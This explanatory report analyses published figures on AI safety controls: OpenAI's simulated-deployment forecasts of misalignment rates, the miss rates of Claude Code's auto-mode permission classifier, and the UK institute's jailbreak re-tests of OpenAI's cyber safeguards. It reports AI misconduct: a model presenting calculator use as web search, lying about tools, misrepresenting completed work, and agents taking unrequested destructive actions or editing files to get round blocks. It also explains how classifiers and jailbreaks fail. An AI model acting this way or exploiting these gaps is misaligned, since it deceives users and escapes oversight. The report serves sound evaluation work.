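| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

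Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were too low, so a developer who relied on them would have declared less misbehaviour than users encountered.

The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the categories, which gives 27 changes between successive models. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 and the challenging prompts in 7, but with so few cases the exact 95% intervals overlap (64% to almost 100%, and 25% to 81%). Three of the challenging prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where they found nothing in any model and so predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

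The registered tests gave weaker support. The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered in early March, the p-value was 0.13.

The simulation scored better than the no-change baseline in 11 of 20 categories but worse on average (p = 0.66), so the first hypothesis was not supported. An earlier calculation had looked more favorable to the simulation (p = 0.20) because someone had copied the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look much worse than it was. Three categories largely decided the corrected result. The simulation did much better than the baseline on lying about tools, worse by about as much on fabricated facts, and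 also worse on calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have nearly tied.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 others. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Still, a developer can never learn from a forecast of no change that something is about to get worse, whereas the simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% success rates in predicting direction, but not the failed hypothesis or the error on calculator hacking.

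### The 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this to the user as a web search. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, which fits the third hypothesis. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 replies.

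Detecting the behaviour was easier than forecasting its rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the observed rate was 35.2. Chance doesn't explain the gap. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, as the size of the GPT-5.2 sample suggests, it was based on about three flagged replies. The exact 95% interval for three in 200,000 has an upper limit of only 4.4 per 100,000.

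OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5 and tail errors that can be "roughly 10x larger". That implies tail errors of about 15, which is roughly consistent with an error of 21. A reader who took the phrase to mean errors of up to 10 would underestimate the tail. The median is also consistent with the full results, in which the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts have a median error of about 1.5 with or without calculator hacking. A developer deciding on a release also needs to know the error in the worst category, which the median doesn't show. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the simulation in its current form.

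### Finding the cause of a gap

After release, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. This same-model replay splits the error into two factors:

observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ same-model replay) × (same-model replay ÷ forecast)

In the first factor, both sides have the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference beyond chance must come from the replay environment, such as different software or tools that respond differently. Williams and colleagues call this the environment fidelity error. In the second factor, the model and environment stay the same and only the conversations change, from GPT-5.2's users to GPT-5.4's. They call this the prefix fidelity error.

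The two errors can cancel. Suppose the observed rate is 20, the same-model replay gives 10 and the forecast is 20. The environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it, so the forecast matches the observed rate. An exact match, such as the one for violent wrongdoing, could arise by chance in this way.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8 there. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since changed. This is better for OpenAI than the opposite result, because engineers can improve a test environment but can't know in advance what users will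 ask a new model.

Operators of other controls can use the same design. If a classifier misses more attacks in production than it did in testing, they can run recent production events through the test setup. If the miss rate matches the production rate, the attacks have changed. If it matches the old test rate, the live system differs from the one they tested.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can also measure the simulation's bias by replaying the current model on its own traffic, but correcting for that bias does not always improve the forecast. The simulation estimated harassment by GPT-5.2 at 37.6 per 100,000 replies, against 56.0 in production. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But the same method would have lowered the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing from 12.0 to about 8, further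 from the observed 11.4.

The choice of weeks also affects the comparison. In the median category, a single model's misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week than between successive models. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so some of the variation may reflect changes to the product. Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasts should probably use the most recent conversations available.

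The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, because one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and remote services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 tasks by its own employees in Codex, its coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation of each task and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI reports that simulated and real misalignment rates for GPT-5.4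 also agreed "just about, within error bars".

### What outsiders can forecast

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations, so the team tested whether others could make forecasts from a public collection. WildChat contains about a million conversations that users agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team drew 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

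Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat test at a rate similar to its production rate, although no conversation from 2023 could have contained it. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of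 a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking judging 10,000 replies from each. The ranking closely matched that of Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial scenarios. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may be lenient towards other OpenAI models. Step 5 is a larger obstacle for an outside auditor, who can forecast a rate from WildChat but can't count what happened in production. Only the developer can do that, and Sheahan and Carroll could measure their errors only because they work at OpenAI.

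### Limits of the declared rates

The production rates cover only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They exclude temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI employees, conversations with attached files, Codex, and the API through which other companies build on the models. Someone planning a crime has a reason to prefer a temporary chat, and a coding agent fails in different ways from a chatbot, so the rates may be wrong outside ordinary consumer use of ChatGPT.

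OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The rates don't account for severity either, so a mild insult and a serious threat both count as one case of harassment. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe failures.

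The same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, which makes the comparison fair but hides errors that affect both sides. If the grader recognised only half of all harassing replies, the true rates for GPT-5.4 would be 73 forecast and 127 observed, and the forecast would still be off by a factor of 1.7. False alarms can make a forecast look better. Suppose the true rates are 1 forecast and 5 observed per 100,000, and the grader wrongly flags another 5 on each side. The measured rates are then 6 and 10, so a fivefold error looks like a 1.7-fold one. OpenAI has had a related problem with fabricated facts, where it suspects that removing personal details from conversations leads the grader to flag some honest replies.

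The declared rates also describe the model without the blocking controls around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates a harassment rate of about 0.056% of replies before any other safeguard acts. OpenAI expects the rate in production to be lower. It calls the method experimental and says the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. An outsider can't work out the residual risk from this figure without knowing the coverage and catch rate of the other safeguards. OpenAI tests some of these layers separately, including GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

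The card for GPT-5.4 contained the same caveat, and a production figure is available for that model. OpenAI estimated at release that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies, and it expected fewer in production. The team later observed 63.4 per 100,000. It is unclear whether the safeguards affected that count. Sheahan and Carroll describe the production rates in their comparison as measured with all safeguards in place. If that is also true of the 63.4, the safeguards should have lowered the observed rate, and the model alone exceeded the forecast by more than the gap suggests. If the count instead includes replies that a safeguard later stopped, it matches the forecast's definition but overstates what users saw.

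OpenAI used the GPT-5.4 estimates mainly to look for large regressions. It wrote that it would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant categories had deteriorated more, but it gave no numerical threshold. By contrast, a bank knows before the year starts that a fifth exception will raise its multiplier.

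## The permission classifier in Claude Code and its conflicting miss rates

The disputed figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, concern a blocking control, whereas OpenAI's forecasts describe what a model writes before any such control acts. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and at first it asked the developer to approve almost every action that could change something. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the developer's place. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

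Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described the residual risk only as lower than that of skipping all permission checks. Anthropic and outside researchers have since published miss rates for the classifier ranging from 0% to 81%.

| Published | Dangerous events tested | Number | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | Actions in Anthropic staff's sessions that went beyond the request | 52 | 17% |
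| At launch | Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| April | Unauthorised actions on ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81.0% |
| April | Those among the 142 that reached the classifier | 91 | 70.3% |
| August | Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11.0% |
| August | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions, after fixes | Not given | 7% |
| August | Hidden instructions in content that the agent read | 720 per model | 0% |

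### How auto mode decides

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation. The first step that applies settles the matter.

1. The developer's own rules come first. They list commands that always run, never run or always need approval.
2. Claude Code then allows the agent to read files and to edit files in the project folder, apart from some protected files.
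3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

Many developers have a rule that lets any Python program run without approval. Auto mode suspends such broad rules because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic warns that they can still let through a command with a destructive argument. Developers can choose a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but this slows the agent.

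The exemption for project files is deliberate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that checking routine edits would slow down ordinary coding, and that developers can review the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and Sonnet 5 by default now. It works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it would block, the second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision. The input includes the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier with them. Leaving out tool output protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions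 in a web page or file that the agent reads. A separate probe scans tool output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

The default rules block actions such as bulk deletion of cloud storage, production deployments and force pushes, which overwrite the shared history of a code repository. A developer can clear most blocks by naming the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo" does not. The built-in rule against sending sensitive data outside has no such exception.

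After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At launch, it ended unattended runs at this limit because nobody was there to ask, which Anthropic described as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for a harmful outcome. According to the current documentation, Claude Code still refuses the action but lets the run continue, so a persistent agent gets more attempts. If the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each attempt, the chance of at least one getting through would be 30% over three attempts and 69% over ten.

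### The launch figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had asked. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside, many of them disguised.

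| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Missed, of 52 overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 artificial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because stopping one harmless action in 12 would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

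A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is about nine misses, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 8% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. For both reasons, 17% is probably too low an estimate of the miss rate on new overeager actions. The miss rate also can't show how many harmful actions take effect in a month, because Anthropic did not report how often Claude Code attempts one.

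In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier might treat the request as consent to a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

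### Ambiguous tasks and unscreened edits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test from April, also examines consent. It uses 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each request authorises an exact list of targets, but some requests are vaguely worded, and similarly named items that belong to other people sit next to the authorised ones. For example, a user might ask to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague also has a job under that ticket.

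Ji and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode on each request, in an isolated environment with simulated tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list of authorised targets.

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
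| Reached the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that bypassed it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate, 73.8% to 87.4%, accounts for actions on the same request being related. In the terms of the harm formula, coverage was 64% (91 of 142 dangerous actions) and the catch rate was 30% (27 of 91). A perfect classifier with the same coverage would still have let 36% of dangerous actions through, while one with complete coverage and the same catch rate would have let 70% through. The classifier's errors on the actions it screened were therefore a larger problem than the unscreened edits, although the unscreened edits are easier to describe and probably easier to fix.

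Of the 51 dangerous edits that bypassed the classifier, 49 came from the task of deleting stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it edited a project file that served as the record of what was in storage. Editing a local file would not delete anything from a real cloud service, so the test probably exaggerates the gap for this task. Ji and colleagues argue that the gap matters where project files control live systems, such as when a team defines its servers in configuration files. The deletion task supplied 84 of the 142 dangerous actions, and without it the miss rate is 64% (37 of 58).

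The test is also limited because Ji and colleagues ran each request only once, with a single model. A human checker agreed with the judging model on 44 of 50 actions, and reversing all six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%. The simulated tasks were designed to be harder than ordinary work. Ji and colleagues also found that the same model safely completed 29.7% of the tasks with no permission checks and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Auto mode prevented some damage but also stopped authorised work, especially in the simulated production environment, where the false alarm rate was 34.8%.

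The launch figure of 17% covers the classifier's two stages, so the closest match in the stress test is 70.3%, not 81.0%. The two rates differ by far more than chance could explain, but they were measured on different dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the workload and do not treat it as an error in Anthropic's measurement. A user's miss rate would depend on their mix of dangerous actions, which neither test measured. If one dangerous action in ten resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled the 52 in Anthropic's test, the classifier would miss about 22%. If half did, it would miss about 44%.

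Independent testing is also awkward because Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for AI agents, had to test it inside Claude Code and could score only the calls that the agent chose to make. It prompted particular calls by putting them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the classifier took it as the user's consent. A tester who put every instruction in the user's message would conclude that the classifier blocks nothing.

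### People and the classifier on the same commands

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study, done before the default changed, that compared the classifier with human reviewers. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands.

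| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89.0% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have reduced the share of commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers also missed most of the commands the classifier missed.

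Testers became less careful as they worked. They refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same. Anthropic sees the same habit among its users, who approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The test results are better evidence because testers should have refused every planted command.

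The gap is large enough to leave little doubt about which did better under these conditions, but the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and a developer about to delete a real database might check more carefully. The study also planted no harmless commands, so it can't show how many false alarms accompany the 89%, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted, so the classifier's 1,053 decisions may amount to far fewer independent trials.

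### Attacks by outside testers

Planted commands test whether a control catches obvious danger, but attackers try to make danger look harmless. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, for a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then repeated the test, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

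On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes, so the held-out result is a better guide to new attacks. Anthropic does not report the held-out miss rate separately, but if the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss about 6% plus 2% of the remaining 88%, or nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval. It also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

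Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times against each model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

With no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if the 720 trials are treated as independent. Counting each of the 72 scenarios as one trial raises the bound to about 4%, which is the safer figure to quote because runs of the same scenario are related.

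The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so there were few for auto mode to stop. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, 720 attempts with auto mode off would produce no successes about half the time.

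The same scenarios were harder for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with no checks and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, though OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a determined attacker would optimise against the model the victim uses.

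Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack outside the 72 scenarios, and that its main variant worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 15% to 95%, and Rehberger cautions that samples this small do not give a general success rate. The result is compatible with 0 in 720, because a bound for one set of attacks does not apply to attacks outside that set.

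Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's odds of success. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate per attempt would be lower for the same attacks.

### Harm in flagged sessions

None of these tests measures damage in ordinary use. The closest evidence is a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly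 requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The result favours auto mode but doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks or been more experienced. All the sessions came from accounts that let Anthropic use their data. A model's labels can also be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't report checking them against human graders.

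The denominator is a more serious problem, because it contains only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them harmful. Under manual approval, the pipeline flags 1,000 sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, which gives 6.3%. In auto mode, suppose that a block by the classifier can trigger a flag. The pipeline might then flag 2,625 sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, which gives 2.4% even though the harm per session is the same in both modes. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag or report how many sessions it compared, so readers can't rule this out. The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, because sessions in auto mode tend to last longer and so have more opportunities for harm.

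Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning some users to the default mode and counting all harmful actions per 1,000 sessions, including actions the pipeline did not flag.

Anthropic's other evidence from real use is a set of actions the classifier blocked. At Anthropic, it stopped deletions that would have removed hundreds of GPUs from running training jobs. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at the launch false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless calls would include at least one false alarm about 10% of the time, so false alarms could account for most of the Gusto figure.

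### Careless approval or careful review

Much of the disagreement about auto mode is over what to compare it with. At launch, Anthropic wrote that a 17% miss rate was a substantial improvement for a developer who skipped all checks but "arguably a regression" for one who carefully approved every action. By August it argued that such careful developers are uncommon. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier catches 89%, replacing people with the classifier reduces harm even though it misses 11%.

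The comparison with actual behaviour is the right one for a default setting, since most users will keep the mode they are given. It does not help a company decide whether auto mode is safe enough for its production systems. Anthropic still recommends that developers themselves review high-stakes changes to those systems. The tester study gives little reason to expect such reviews to work, unless people pay more attention when prompts are rare. The decline over long sessions and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggest that they might, but nobody has measured how well developers review a few important actions.

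In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack that arrives as a malicious software package and looks like a normal step in the developer's work. He would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

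In the harm formula, a classifier reduces the share of dangerous actions that take effect, while isolation reduces the damage that any of them can do. An agent without a password for the production database can't delete it, whether the classifier's miss rate is 7% or 70%. Isolation also protects against attacks that nobody has thought to test. Anthropic objects that a sandbox, which cuts the agent off from the rest of the computer and the network, needs new configuration for each new capability, and that many tasks require network access. Developers who find it too much trouble may turn off all protection.

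The two measures can run together, and Anthropic's documentation describes the classifier as a second gate behind the developer's own permission rules. The uncertain miss rate is a good reason to enforce the strictest limits outside the classifier. A company can forbid an action outright with a deny rule, but a rule that matches the text of a command may not block the same command written another way, a weakness that removing the agent's credentials avoids.

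### Other Claude apps

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic gave no new miss rate for these apps and noted that the published data are specific to Claude Code. Its browser product already had a similar check. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes how the check compares consequential actions, such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file, with the user's original request.

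How well a classifier catches force pushes and database deletions is poor evidence of how well it will catch harmful messages and form submissions. A developer can restore an edited source file from version control but can't unsend an email. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic adds each new successful attack to a library it uses to train models and safeguards, which should help against known forms of prompt injection. To estimate the miss rate on overeager actions, Anthropic would need a new set of real cases from these apps, much larger than the 52 it collected for Claude Code.

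## OpenAI's cyber safeguards and the UK institute's re-tests

Auto mode mostly guards against an agent that does too much while trying to help. The cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models have to stop people who want help with an attack and will try another approach when one fails. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it rated the model's cyber capability High, one level below Critical, the top of its risk scale. In the system card, OpenAI describes several layers of protection:

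1. Training teaches the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords.
2. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity.
3. If it does, a second model reasons about which type of threat the response falls under, and blocks high-risk responses.
4. Accounts that reach defined risk thresholds may go to automated or human review, which can end in tighter limits, a suspension or a ban.
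5. Verified defenders can apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that permits some riskier work, such as malware analysis.

### Two statements about GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to bypass these safeguards before the release. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration issue, so AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked.

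OpenAI also ran campaigns with other outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

Both statements can be true because they concern different attacks on different versions. AISI broke an earlier configuration, and OpenAI's claim covers the final one. The claim is also limited to jailbreaks from "these campaigns", which OpenAI describes separately from AISI's test. OpenAI does not state whether the final configuration blocked AISI's jailbreak. Its claim covers only "verified" and "high-severity" failures, so it excludes milder or unconfirmed ones.

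AISI's statement, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, agrees with the card on the jailbreak and the failed verification. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same facts, but its heading "A universal jailbreak bypassed every safeguard" overstates the finding. AISI showed that the model would answer the prohibited queries, but not that someone could use the jailbreak for weeks without losing the account.

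### What a replay of known attacks measures

Suppose skilled testers could find 100 universal jailbreaks for a model, and a campaign finds 20 of them. One developer blocks only those 20. Another fixes a deeper weakness, which blocks the same 20 and 30 of the 80 that nobody has found. Both can truthfully report that the final version blocks every jailbreak from the campaign, although 80 remain in one model and 50 in the other.

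To tell the narrow fix from the deeper one, the developers could withhold ten of the 20 jailbreaks from their engineers and use them only for the final test. The narrow fix would block none of these ten, and the deeper fix about four. Apollo Research's held-out attacks on Claude Code's classifier served this purpose. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.5 cyber campaigns gives no held-out result. It also omits the number of jailbreaks, so a reader can't calculate a confidence bound.

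Replaying known attacks is still worth doing, because it would detect a fix that doesn't work or a later change that reopens an old gap. Software engineers call this regression testing. It measures the catch rate only on attacks the developer already knows, and a new attacker will avoid those.

### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

In July 2026 OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new layer of safeguards for Sol and Terra, in which classifiers monitor the patterns of activity inside the model while it writes. If a pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the reply until a separate check decides whether to block it.

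OpenAI also published the monitoring system's catch rates, which were 80.6% for cybersecurity and 94.8% for biology. The test examples were deliberately difficult and included borderline cases from real use, conversations from OpenAI's investigators and artificial cases of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in use. The 19.4% miss rate for cybersecurity therefore can't be applied to ordinary traffic, and it doesn't account for the model's own refusals.

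The card's best-known figure is that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. The increase could come from more attacks, a better catch rate or more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model. It also reports that Sol's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests, so much of the increase may come from stricter rules or from the new classifiers sending more material to the monitor.

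OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia A100s, or about 80 chips running for a year. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards at first test | 10.0% |
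| Jailbreak, safeguards after fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, whereas some jailbreaks degrade a model so much that it is no longer useful. The last two rows show that the fixes worked against this attack. The 0% again comes from a replay, since OpenAI made the fixes after studying the same jailbreak.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. Over several rounds, AISI also reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). The jailbreaks often took testers only hours to develop and appeared to preserve the model's skill on public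 benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The card reports no AISI test of the configuration that OpenAI launched.

OpenAI's main argument for the release is that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. If a monitor missed each of five steps independently at the 19.4% rate, all five would get through only about once in 3,600 attempts. But a universal jailbreak that gets one step through will probably get the others through as well, so the misses would not be independent. AISI's jailbreaks for long tasks suggest that this can happen in practice.

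Account enforcement depends less on any single reply than the other barriers do, so it could stop an attacker who has a working jailbreak but has to use it hundreds of times. OpenAI describes how enforcement works for all three models covered in this section, but gives no figures for what share of abusive accounts it catches or how long that takes.

### GPT-6 Astra: old attacks blocked, new ones found

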